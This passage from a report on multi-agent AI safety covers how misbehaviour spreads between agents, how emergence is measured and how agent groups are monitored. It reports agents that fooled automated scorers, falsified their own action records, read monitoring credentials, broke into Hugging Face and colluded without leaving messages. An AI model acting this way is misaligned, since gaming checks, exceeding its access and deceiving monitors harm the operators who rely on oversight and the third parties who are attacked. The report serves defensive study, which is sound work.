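The evidence for this is thin, however, because there was only one mixed town, and its agents influenced one another throughout, so the town is a single observation. If it drew evenly on the four models, it had only two or three Claude agents. They may have copied their neighbours' bad behaviour, or they may have stolen because the town was poorer or more dangerous. Placing Claude agents among scripted criminals in an otherwise comfortable town would help separate these explanations.

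Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells agents and the systems that coordinate them to businesses. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, used the study to argue that safeguards inside models will never be enough, and he proposes adding a layer of formal verification (mathematical proof that a system obeys its rules). That may be a good idea, but a study of five simulated towns can't rule out that improving the models would be enough.

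### Can misbehaviour spread?

Economists studied how bad behaviour spreads long before language models existed. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) cites Ellison's 1993 proof that a less rewarding but less risky strategy can quickly take over a network if players interact only with their neighbours.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether ideas can spread between language-model agents. They gave one member of a six-agent coding team a belief and the urge to spread it, then checked whether the others endorsed the belief in their own memory files. Some beliefs were benign, such as a deep love of whales, and others were harmful, such as the belief that AI should dominate humans.

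The benign ideas generally spread better. In one run, a team of agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 put its coding project aside to work on translating whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, although it had no access to email. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Gemini agents that had adopted harmful beliefs often discussed converting or excluding agents that hadn't, but they rarely did anything seriously harmful.

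To study larger networks, the researchers passed ideas along a chain of agents that met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings. If an agent passes an idea on with probability p, the idea tends to spread exponentially once each agent meets more than 1/p others. That threshold is two others at p = 0.5 and a hundred at p = 0.01.

Many of the ideas changed as they spread. A call for AI rights became a general promise to treat other minds with respect, and a message about American dominance became a note about the type of computer the agents were running on. In both cases, agents kept passing on a message, but it no longer contained the original goal.

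A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune, even when the researchers tried to develop ideas to get past it. Some of the warned agents talked the infected agent out of its belief. Agents with work to do were less likely to spread ideas than idle ones, mostly because they got distracted. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

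This is reassuring about strange ideologies, but less so about the kind of spread seen at OpenAI. The researchers planted each idea and used another model to refine its wording over many generations. Nobody planted the exploits that spread among OpenAI's agents, which passed them on because other agents with the same problem could use them. Agents that have learned to distrust manifestos may still accept helpful tips from other agents. Anderson also suggests that the planted ideas may have been easy to stop partly because realistic ones are hard to simulate.

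Some influences between agents may be harder to notice. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, gave the first agent in a chain of six a preference for a meaningless cue that its model associated with a particular animal. Later agents named that animal more often, even though no message in the runs analysed mentioned it. The effect weakened at each step. Conversations about random cues also changed the agents' answers, and the effect on the sixth agent was significantly larger than this baseline for only three of the ten animals.

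The effect on honesty was smaller still. The researchers chose some cues to make agents more truthful and others to make them less so. On a test of common misconceptions, the two sets of agents differed by 1 percentage point at the start of the chain and by 0.4 points at the third agent. Both sets scored between about 4 and 8 points below an agent with a neutral prompt and no conversation, so having a conversation seems to have mattered far more than the choice of cue. The models were also small and old. The result is still worrying because the messages contained nothing suspicious for a filter to detect.

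An agent may also pass misbehaviour on to its own later sessions. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that this happened with every model tested, although the researchers had first given the agents a misaligned prompt. Attackers can also write instructions designed to spread by similar routes.

### Are these just single-agent faults, repeated?

A sceptic could say that these problems are faults in individual agents rather than in the group. If three agents sabotage their rivals, each of the three is faulty. On this view, developers should fix each agent, and the group will then behave well.

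Some evidence supports this. The newer Claude model nearly closed two of the three gaps that Shen and colleagues found, and a short warning to each agent stopped most of the spread of harmful ideas. The agents that chose the same branch names were repeating a single habit, which appeared 18 times. Most of OpenAI's agents joined the attack for reasons related to their own tasks.

The objection is weaker for the advertising agents, because neither shows a fault when alone. Agent 1 applies the same rule in both situations, and only the presence of agent 2 changes the answer. In the consultancy, an agent that makes honest financial projections is doing its job properly, even if the finished proposal is unethical. De Marzo and colleagues make a similar point about their groups that got stuck on the opinion their members were inclined against. Questioned separately, each agent gave the answer it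 preferred and would have passed a standard safety test.

The sceptic can reply that following the majority is a tendency of each agent, which a tester could find by showing one agent a fake majority. This is correct, since whatever a group does follows from how each member responds to what it encounters, and so the disagreement is partly about words. But the tester has to know what to show the agent, and groups create situations that their designers didn't foresee. Few people testing a translation agent would have thought to include two rivals that lock it out of its account. Now that Anthropic has seen this happen, testers could easily add it to a test for a single agent.

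Anderson distinguishes two ways the group at OpenAI could have made things worse. Contact with the others may have made each agent less aligned, or the group, considered as an agent itself, may have been less aligned than its members. The first problem calls for agents that resist bad influence, and the second for better ways of dividing work and passing on objections. Emergence AI's mixed town looks more like the first and the consultancy more like the second. Even so, using Opus 4.5 nearly closed the consultancy's gap without changing how the agents were organised, so better members can sometimes make up for a badly designed group.

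## How can emergence be measured?

It is hard to tell whether a fault lies in the agents or in their group without measuring what the group adds. Researchers have two strategies. One is to name a behaviour in advance and look for its causes. Anthropic did this with its simulated sellers by removing their private channel and checking whether they still matched prices. This strategy works with any model and any number of agents, and the results are easy to interpret. But testers can only look for behaviours that someone has thought of. Before July 2026, few people would have thought to count how many agents risk their own task to help strangers learn how a scorer works.

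The other strategy is to compare a description of the parts with a description of the whole, and look for anything that appears only in the second. Because this strategy doesn't start from a list of known dangers, it could in principle detect new ones. But it needs a theory of what counts as "only in the whole", and in early 2025 Hammond and colleagues still listed theories of emergent capabilities and goals as directions for future research.

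### Information that no single agent carries

Suppose two agents each toss a fair coin, and a lamp lights up if the coins land differently, a rule logicians call exclusive-or. Someone who sees both coins knows whether the lamp is on, but seeing just one leaves them with an even chance of guessing correctly. One bit is the information that settles a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, so each coin alone carries 0 bits about the lamp and the two together carry 1. Information that several sources carry jointly but not individually is called synergy.

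Other rules give other kinds of information.

| When the lamp is on | Coin 1 alone | Coin 2 alone | Both coins | Kind of information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The coins differ | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | Synergistic |
| Coin 1 shows heads | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Unique to coin 1 |
| Coin 1 shows heads, and coin 2 always matches it | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundant |

Real groups usually mix all of these. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, recommend a method that splits the total into four parts:

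I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

Here X₁ and X₂ are two agents' actions, and Y is the outcome. Riedl and Rosas count a group's behaviour as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

Data alone can't determine the sizes of the four parts. An observer can measure what each agent's behaviour reveals separately and what both reveal together, but that gives only three numbers for four unknowns. Researchers therefore have to add a definition, and they have proposed several that conflict.

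In the earlier example, two agents can leak customer records only by working together. If each does its part on half of all days, independently of the other, a leak happens on a quarter of days. Knowing what both agents did gives 0.81 bits of information about whether there was a leak, and knowing what only one of them did gives 0.31. A common definition sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of the two individual figures, which leaves 0.50 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas also work through a definition that counts only what someone could learn about the outcome without learning anything about either agent alone. Knowing whether the two agents did the same thing meets that condition and gives 0.31 bits. An investigator who set a threshold of 0.4 bits would therefore flag this pair under the first definition but not the second.

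The number of parts in the full decomposition also grows quickly, from 4 for two agents to 18 for three, 7,579 for five and nearly 8 million for six. Researchers therefore usually test pairs or other small subsets, which can miss synergy among more agents. If the lamp lit up whenever an odd number of three coins showed heads, seeing any two coins would not help predict whether it was lit, so a test of pairs would find no synergy.

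### A guessing game for ten agents

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten agents playing a guessing game. In each round, every agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many others there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Agents that all reason alike will usually fail, because ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten. If the target were 137, their total would swing between 130 and 140. To win, the agents would have to guess different numbers, such as seven guessing 14 and three guessing 13.

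Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended halving the remaining range each time. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

One of Riedl's tests measures synergy in pairs. It asks how much two agents' current guesses jointly reveal about their next guesses that neither reveals alone, and takes the median over all 45 pairs. Another test asks whether the group's error, meaning the gap between its total and the target, predicts its own next value better than the agents do:

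Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next).

V is the group's error, Xₖ is agent k's guess, and the sum runs over all the agents. A positive score suggests emergence. A negative score is inconclusive, because the formula subtracts shared information once for every agent that has it. For example, if the group's error and the guesses of all ten agents contained the same 1 bit of information, the score would be 1 − 10 = −9.

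Both tests can mislead when there are only a few rounds of data, because even random guesses will then seem to contain patterns. Riedl therefore compared each group with shuffled versions of its data. One kind of shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps each round's total the same but destroys any stable roles. Another rearranges blocks of rounds, which keeps each round intact but breaks the link between what the agents did earlier and later.

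On the Ψ test, about 3.5% of groups differed significantly from their shuffled data at the usual 5% threshold, slightly fewer than expected by chance. But results across the 600 groups leaned towards emergence so consistently that the pooled p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no emergence) was below 10⁻¹⁶. The test can therefore detect a tendency across hundreds of groups, but it can't establish whether a particular group is emergent, and investigators usually have only one group to study after an incident.

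The test of pairs was more sensitive, and 32% of groups stood out on it. But which prompt produced the synergy depended on how Riedl prepared the data.

| Test of synergy in pairs | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups that stood out, with guesses sorted into two levels | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| p-value with three levels, after removing steady trends | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.99 |
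| p-value with three levels, after removing what simple range-halving would produce | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.025 |

The results in the last two rows conflict. Riedl considers the comparison in the last row stricter because it removes the effect of agents following the feedback independently. That is a good reason to prefer it, but a single p-value of 0.025 among so many tests is weak evidence that thinking about others creates synergy.

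The evidence that the third prompt made groups more coordinated is much stronger. The current guesses of three agents typically helped to predict the group's next error with that prompt, but not with the other two. Three agents' guesses predicted it no better than those of the best two among them, so the coordination was between pairs. The agents also settled more often into stable roles, such as consistently guessing low. Yet the groups did not win significantly more often. The combination of synergy and redundancy predicted success, though neither did by itself, which makes sense in a game where agents have to aim for the same total by guessing different numbers.

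Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Three won about as often as GPT-4.1 and showed signs of emergence on most of the tests. The fourth, the small Llama 3.1 8B, won at most 14% of its games with any prompt, but its groups still passed some of the tests.

### Scoring a goal

If ascribing a goal to something is justified when it helps to predict behaviour, a measure of goal-directedness should say how much it helps. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start by choosing a goal to test. They work out what something with that goal would do at every level of competence, assuming as little else about it as possible. They then take the level that best predicts the actual behaviour and compare its predictions with random guessing. For a single decision with k options, the score is

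max over β of E[ln p(choice)] − ln(1/k), where p(choice) is proportional to exp(β × utility).

The number β stands for competence. At 0 the choice is random, and at high values it is almost always the best one available.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that choice a probability of 80%. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choices is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a prediction that gives each side 50%. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moved at random would score 0. One that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always avoided it, because its behaviour is just as closely tied to the cheese.

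MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on programs that moved around a simulated grid of 40 squares to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. The score fell as the programs' moves became more random. It also fell when the researchers made the goal easier to reach, even though the programs' moves were still optimal. Reaching an easy goal is weak evidence of trying to reach it, since many other behaviors would also reach it.

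The method could be extended to groups by treating the members as one decision-maker. Suppose two agents each check one of two servers every night. Each seems to choose at random, but they never choose the same server. Taken separately, each agent scores 0 for the goal of having both servers checked. The pair has four options and always picks one of the two that achieve the goal, so it scores ln(1/2) − ln(1/4) = 0.69. A high score for the group and low scores for its members would be a sign of an emergent goal. Synergy about whether both servers were checked would be zero here, because that outcome never varies.

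The score depends heavily on which variables the investigator looks at. Anything that behaves predictably gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so scoring a language model on the goal of producing its own text would be pointless. If the investigator leaves out the variable that the system pursues, the score can be misleadingly low. There is some truth in the title *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), because investigators can reasonably disagree about which goals to test, but those who agree on the goal and the variables will compute the same number from the same behaviour.

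### Diagrams of who influences whom

A score for a group's goal doesn't show how the agents bring about the outcome. A diagram called a causal game can help. Its points represent each agent's decisions, what each agent wants, and facts about the environment, and its arrows show which of these influence others. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) is the main work on the subject.

Such a diagram could help explain why so many agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. At least two arrows could lead into each agent's decision to join, one from the discovery that the attack could work and one from the number of agents already taking part. Telling agents about the discovery but not about the agents already taking part would cut the second arrow.

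Diagrams can also reveal incentives that belong only to the group, like those of the actor and critic in the maze.

It is difficult to know which agents influence which. Among ten agents, there are 90 ways that one could directly influence another, and among 1,200 there are more than 1.4 million. The influence that matters may also be one that nobody would have expected. Before OpenAI's agents began leaving notes on the service that installed their software, a diagram of the system would probably have shown no connection between them.

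### Separating control from cooperation

Delegation games measure how well agents serve their principals when each principal has one agent and the agents affect one another. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, define four quantities, each between 0 and 1:

- Individual alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's.
- Individual capability is how close an agent comes to its best possible response to what the others do.
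- Collective alignment is how closely the agents' preferences match one another's.
- Collective capability is how far the agents get from the result of selfish play towards the best total they could achieve.

In their example, two self-driving cars can each take the motorway or the road along the beach. If both take the same road, it becomes congested. The table gives the utility of each outcome for the cars and their passengers, with car 1 and its passenger first.

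| Car 1 | Car 2 | Cars' utilities | Cars' total | Passengers' utilities | Passengers' total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motorway | Motorway | 3, 3 | 6 | 2, 3 | 5 |
| Motorway | Beach | 6, 2 | 8 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| Beach | Motorway | 2, 6 | 8 | 4, 6 | 10 |
| Beach | Beach | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 3 |

To compare preferences, Sourbut and colleagues rescale each column of utilities to run from −1 to 1. They then calculate d, the largest disagreement between an agent and its principal over any outcome. Individual alignment is 1 − d/2. Car 1 and its passenger disagree most about the third outcome, which is the passenger's favourite (1) but rather bad for the car (−1/3), so d is 4/3 and their alignment is 1/3. Car 2 is much closer to its passenger, with an alignment of 5/6. Collective alignment compares each car with the average of the two. The largest disagreement is 2/3 for both cars, so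 their collective alignment is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

Capability depends on how the cars actually drive. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so two selfish cars will both take it and get a total of 6. The best possible total is 8. If the cars can reliably get at least 7, they have closed half of the gap between 6 and 8, so their collective capability is 0.5.

The cars have no reason to prefer either of the two outcomes worth 8, but one gives the passengers a total of 6 and the other gives them 10. Even perfectly cooperative cars could therefore leave their passengers much worse off than necessary, because car 1's goals differ from its passenger's.

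Sourbut and colleagues prove that any of the four quantities can take any value while the other three stay the same. A developer therefore can't infer anything about how well agents will cooperate from measurements of their individual alignment and capability. The researchers also construct a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which every agent is perfectly capable and perfectly aligned with its principal, but the only equilibrium is almost as bad for the principals as possible.

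Alignment is much easier to estimate from observation than capability. To estimate capability, an observer has to see the agents both alone and together, because agents that always cooperate never show how they would do alone. Even then, the method that Sourbut and colleagues propose gives only an upper limit. If the two cars' total always fell between 7 and 8, the observer could conclude that their collective capability was at most 7/8, although it was really 0.5.

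### What the measures require

These approaches differ greatly in how practical they are.

| Approach | Data needed | Growth in cost with more agents | Trials so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming a behaviour | Records of the behaviour with and without the suspected cause | Roughly proportional to the number of agents | Recent models, such as Mythos 5 |
| Synergy in pairs | Many rounds of numerical data for every agent | Proportional to the number of pairs, which is 45 for 10 agents and 719,400 for 1,200 | GPT-4.1 and models of similar age |
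| Goal-directedness | The ability to run alternative behaviours in the same environment | Exponential if the group counts as one decision-maker | Programs in a small simulated grid |
| Causal games | What each agent wants, sees and influences | Possible direct influences grow with the square of the number of agents, and predicting the agents' strategies is harder still | Simple theoretical models |
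| Delegation games | Utilities of agents and principals, with the agents seen alone and together | Exponential, from 4 outcomes for two cars to 1,024 for ten | Randomly generated games |

Only the first approach has kept up with the frontier, since even the models in Riedl's experiments are now far behind it.

Working agents also produce messages and code rather than numbers. To measure their synergy, researchers would first have to sort everything the agents do into a few categories, and finer categories require a lot of data. If guesses are sorted into two levels, two agents' current and next guesses can combine in 16 ways. Three levels give 81 combinations, and two levels for all ten agents at once give more than a million. About 23% of the games in Riedl's main experiment ended before the tenth round, so each of those games provided little data to spread across the combinations.

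A simpler option is to test a group of agents only on tasks that no member can do alone, even with as many attempts as the whole group gets. Riedl and Rosas discuss a study of people working with an AI system, in which people improved even on questions that the AI couldn't answer by itself, so the AI wasn't simply giving them the answers. Testing agents in this way could establish that there was some synergy, though not how much, and it would work with any model.

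### Does synergy mean danger?

A group can have high synergy without being dangerous. The lamp's rule is a standard way of splitting a secret between two people so that neither can use it without the other. Two agents that each held half of a password this way would have the maximum possible synergy, and the split would make them safer. Riedl warns against reading sophisticated cognition into synergy, which also arises in very simple systems. The Llama groups that passed some of the tests still lost most of their games and posed little threat.

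Some dangerous groups would have very little synergy. If copies of one model all fail on the same input, their behaviour is redundant, because watching one copy is enough to predict the rest. Riedl and Rosas state as a general principle that identical components can't produce synergy. A test for synergy would therefore give this kind of correlated failure its lowest score.

The four measures in delegation games have a different limitation, which is that they ignore harm to anyone outside the game. Sellers that collude to keep prices high can score well on all four, because each serves its own principal and together they come close to the largest total profit. Their customers pay more, but that loss doesn't count unless someone adds the customers to the game.

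## How could a running system of agents be monitored?

Reading each agent's record separately misses group behaviour because the evidence often lies in connections between the records. A group-level monitor looks for those connections while the agents are working. Measures of synergy need many rounds of tidy numerical data, so practical monitors use simpler signs.

Suppose an online shop uses 200 agents to decide on refunds. They work separately but share a file of tips. One agent writes in the file that refunds under £50 don't need a receipt. This is false, but it sounds like shop policy and saves work, so other agents follow it.

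### Recording who influenced whom

The shop first needs a record of the agents' messages, the shared files they read or change, the money and computing power they use, and the tasks they delegate to one another. If it records only changes to files, it will find the author of the false tip but not the agents that acted on it.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Australia's industry department published in August 2026, also recommends recording how each agent interpreted what it received. Investigators could then tell whether the author invented the tip or misread a real policy. Each entry needs a timestamp. The transcripts that OpenAI gave METR after the attack on Hugging Face had no timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them.

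The monitor then links the entries into a graph. If one agent writes to the tip file and another later reads it, one arrow runs from the writer to the file and a second from the file to the reader. The graph shows only the routes that information took.

An arrow shows only that one agent could have influenced another. To check whether it did, the shop could rerun the reader without the tip and see whether it still approves the refund. One part of the monitor in *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) makes a similar comparison. It estimates how much the probabilities of an agent's actions depend on what another agent passed to it.

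Detailed checks are expensive. METR traced messages on the agents' board to the agents that wrote and read them, and used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days, or about $300 for each of its roughly 1,300 transcripts. METR ran many analyses, so a single pass would cost less, but few companies could afford such checks for every agent every day. A running monitor therefore needs signs that are cheap to detect to decide where to look more closely.

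### Warning signs

| Sign | In the shop | Possible harmless cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden similarity | Refunds without receipts rise from 2% to 30% in an afternoon | The shop changed its policy |
| A new hub | Sixty agents start relying on one agent's notes | Only that agent can read a supplier's records |
| An unplanned channel | Agents start leaving notes in the stock database | They are reporting real stock problems |
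| A goal passed along | Agents try to avoid asking for receipts, although no instruction says so | A manager told one agent to pass on a new instruction |

OpenAI's test agents showed all four signs in July 2026. Hundreds of them turned to the same target, a few assigned much of the work, and the goal of fooling the scorer spread through an unapproved message board.

A program can find the first three signs by counting actions and arrows and by comparing the channels agents use with an approved list. Goals are harder to follow because agents restate them in their own words. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests labelling each instruction with its origin and keeping the label as the instruction moves between agents. If an agent waived a receipt, the label would show that the instruction came from another agent's note instead of the shop's policy. But the note may affect everything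 the agent does after reading it, and if the monitor labels all of that too, almost everything will soon carry the label.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that a system has a million interactions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor that catches 99% of harmful interactions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones sounds excellent. It will catch about 10 harmful interactions, but it will also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

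(10 × 0.99) / (10 × 0.99 + 999,990 × 0.001) ≈ 1%.

Catching the remaining 1% of harmful interactions would barely change this. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000.

Monitoring interactions in groups can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose that the million interactions come from 10,000 projects with 100 interactions each, and that all 10 harmful interactions belong to the same project. False alarms then average 0.1 per project. If they occur independently, a monitor that alerts staff only when a project has at least three flags would raise one or two false alarms a day instead of 1,000, and it would almost certainly catch the harmful project.

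This rule would miss nearly all isolated harmful interactions, so the shop would still need to check individual agents. False alarms also tend to cluster. For example, if the shop changes its refund policy, all 200 agents will legitimately change their behaviour on the same day.

Honest groups can resemble colluding ones in other ways too. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) studies monitors of groups of agents that discuss a decision for four rounds while some members may be secretly steering it. Its test cases include agents that use a private channel honestly, groups that favour an option because of openly stated costs, and agents that refuse instructions to collude. Flagging the refusals would penalise behaviour that operators want. The results also depend on whether the monitor has to catch every attempt at collusion or only the successful ones.

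### Whom to alert and what to stop

Checking the 1,010 daily alarms at five minutes each would take 84 hours, a full day's work for about eleven people. They would see roughly a hundred false alarms for every real one, and would probably start dismissing alarms without checking them properly.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends limiting how many cases each reviewer handles. If too many cases come in, the system should slow down or pause its less important agents. Automatic rules can handle low-risk actions that are easy to undo, which leaves reviewers more time for the rest. The report also suggests adding known bad cases to the queue to see whether reviewers catch them.

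False alarms are easier to tolerate when the response is reversible and causes little disruption. The shop could lock the tip file and hold refunds without receipts for an hour, which would inconvenience a few customers. It could also shut down all 200 agents, but that would stop every refund. If it shut down only the agent that wrote the tip, the tip would stay in the file.

Stopping an orchestrator may not stop its subagents. The report recommends passing the shutdown signal on to them and giving every agent a time limit in case the signal fails.

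Someone also needs the authority to stop the agents and must know when to use it. On 27 June, a security tool at OpenAI detected agents scanning the research network. The staff who investigated found that agents in an ExploitGym test were using an internal service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. But the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later. A more sensitive monitor would not have helped, because the tool had detected the scanning and the staff's diagnosis was largely right.

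### Records that agents can't change

A monitor needs accurate records. The operator can protect them by giving each entry a hash, a short code computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If an agent later changes an entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither do those that follow. An agent that controlled the whole log could recompute all the hashes, so the operator should regularly copy the latest one to a place the agents can't reach.

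Hashing makes a log tamper-evident, meaning that later changes are detectable, but it doesn't help if an entry was false from the start. METR found that agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The cases it found were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer rather than people.

OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors. Those logs may be separate from the transcripts METR received, or the two investigations may have looked at different attempts. Either way, the operator needs a second record from outside the agent's environment, such as network logs. The monitoring system also needs protection. On 19 July agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

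The choice of model to read the records also matters. METR's reviewing agents shared a model with some of the attackers and tended to side with them. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the reviewing agent didn't make clear that the change was malicious. When METR had another agent check the review, the second reviewer suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

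A monitor from a different model family is less likely to share such blind spots. If two monitors each miss 1% of harmful cases, both miss one in 100 when they make the same mistakes, but only one in 10,000 when their mistakes are independent. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so the true figure is probably in between. Using another company's model may also mean showing it confidential records.

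### Coordination that leaves no messages

Agents may coordinate without leaving anything suspicious in their messages. In one test environment in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 cases of collusion. The researchers instead looked for collusion in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it produces text.

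Papers on such monitors usually report an AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a random case of collusion a higher suspicion score than a random honest case. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In a task designed so that reading the transcripts wouldn't help, the best method scored at least 0.99 on every model. In a simulated auction, the monitor in *Beyond the Transcript* averaged 0.993 when all the agents ran on the same model and 0.854 when they ran on different ones. It still scored at least 0.917 with up to 100 bidders running on the same model.

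These scores are less reassuring when collusion is rare. If the suspicion scores of honest and collusive cases are normally distributed with equal variance, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.993 that wrongly flags 0.1% of honest cases will catch about 65% of collusion. With an AUROC of 0.854, it will catch about 5%. Reading activations also requires access to the model's internals. A company rarely has that access for its own agents if it rents the model, and almost never has it for anyone else's agents.

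Monitoring the effects of agents' behavior is often more practical than reading their messages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Tracking margins could have revealed the rise even though the algorithms, which were not language models, had no explicit way to communicate and so left no messages to read.

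*Colosseum* (2026) applies this idea to groups of language-model agents that are supposed to cooperate. It measures how far a coalition's actions serve its own objective instead of the whole group's. It also tests whether agents behave differently when they are given secret channels to communicate through, which could reveal a tendency to collude before it does any harm.

Monitoring effects can reveal that something is wrong, but often not why, and only after some of the harm has happened. Limits on what agents can do are useful because they work even if nobody notices a problem. These limits have to apply to the group as well as to each agent. If each of the shop's 200 agents can refund £500 a day, together they can lose the shop £100,000 a day without any of them exceeding its limit. A joint limit of £5,000 a day would cap that loss, whatever the cause.

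### Agents from different organisations

In the cases discussed so far, one organisation controls every agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this singular governance and distinguishes it from two other tiers, in which no organisation can see everything.

| Tier | Example | Who can see what | Who can stop what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singular governance | One shop's refund agents | The shop can see every agent | The shop can stop every agent |
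| Federated governance | Sellers' agents on a marketplace with shared rules | Each seller sees inside its own agents, and the marketplace sees the activity that passes through it | Each seller can stop its own agents, and the marketplace can suspend any seller's agent |
| Open environments | Agents that deal with strangers on the internet | Each organisation sees its own agents and what strangers send them | Each organisation can stop only its own agents |

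A company can be wrong about which tier it is in. If the shop's customers start using AI assistants to request refunds, its agents are dealing with agents that the shop can't inspect, even though the shop hasn't changed anything.

On a marketplace, each seller can keep a digitally signed record of its own agents' actions, and investigators can combine these records. Signing a record commits the seller to it but doesn't prove that it is accurate. Sellers make more money when their agents collude, so they have little reason to look for collusion. The report therefore recommends that the marketplace's rules require sellers to monitor their agents and share the results. The marketplace can watch for prices that move together and automatically suspend trading when they do. It should probably keep the detailed data to itself, since sellers could use one another's data to collude.

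In open environments, nobody can monitor the whole system. Organisations could voluntarily combine what each of them sees, but the methods for this are at an early stage. If a failure spread through several shared services, their operators would have to act together. The report finds that they have no forum for coordinating and no clear legal protection if they interrupt a service.

### The cost to privacy

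Monitoring is also a form of surveillance. The shop's agents discuss customers' names and purchases, and agents from different companies may exchange trade secrets, so a log of their conversations would be valuable to a thief.

A monitor could record which agents communicate and when, but not what their messages contain. It would still find new hubs and many unplanned channels, and it could detect from the agents' actions if they suddenly became similar. It would have much more trouble spotting a goal that agents pass along in their messages.

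As a compromise, the shop could replace customers' names with codes, since a monitor rarely needs to know who is getting a refund. Organisations can also share patterns instead of raw data. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank-messaging network, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection without sharing customer data. But removing names isn't always enough. The same report notes that another party can infer private facts from what an agent refuses or concedes over many messages, and anyone with a long log could do the same.

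Deleting records sooner would protect privacy but make investigations harder. OpenAI began investigating its agents in July and traced their first message board back to 12 May. If it had deleted its logs after 30 days, it could not have traced the board back that far.

### What OpenAI changed after the attack

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it requires automated monitoring of chains of thought when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. It also requires this monitoring whenever its more powerful Astra models run with tools outside training and tests. OpenAI is also adding sensors to the machines that agents run on, and tripwires, which are decoys that set off an alarm if an agent touches them.

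OpenAI has also changed how it responds to alarms. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitors finding something concerning, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is building a system to stop tests when nobody responds, and eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown. It is also writing rules on who can stop a run and what staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. Under such a rule, staff should have escalated the June alarm to someone senior.

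An hour would have been fast enough in July, when agents ran commands on a Hugging Face server about eleven and a half hours after they first extracted private data from it. But pausing work whenever an alarm might be real is practical only if severe alarms are rare, and OpenAI doesn't say how many false alarms its monitors raise.

OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI already knew what to look for, and had tuned the monitors it used in its investigation to catch this kind of behaviour. Future models may also be harder to read. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5 discusses the model's tendency to produce illegible reasoning after training for performance.

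*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI is also training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to stop when a task is impossible, and adding reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour. The Australian report advises developers to keep monitors' scores out of training, since agents might learn to avoid detection instead of behaving better. OpenAI doesn't explain how it will keep those scores separate from training.

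Most of OpenAI's new monitoring covers individual agents' reasoning and the machines they run on. Unauthorised coordination is now a reason to escalate, but the company doesn't describe a monitor that would find it by linking different agents' records.

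## What do today's agent protocols secure, and what do they leave open?

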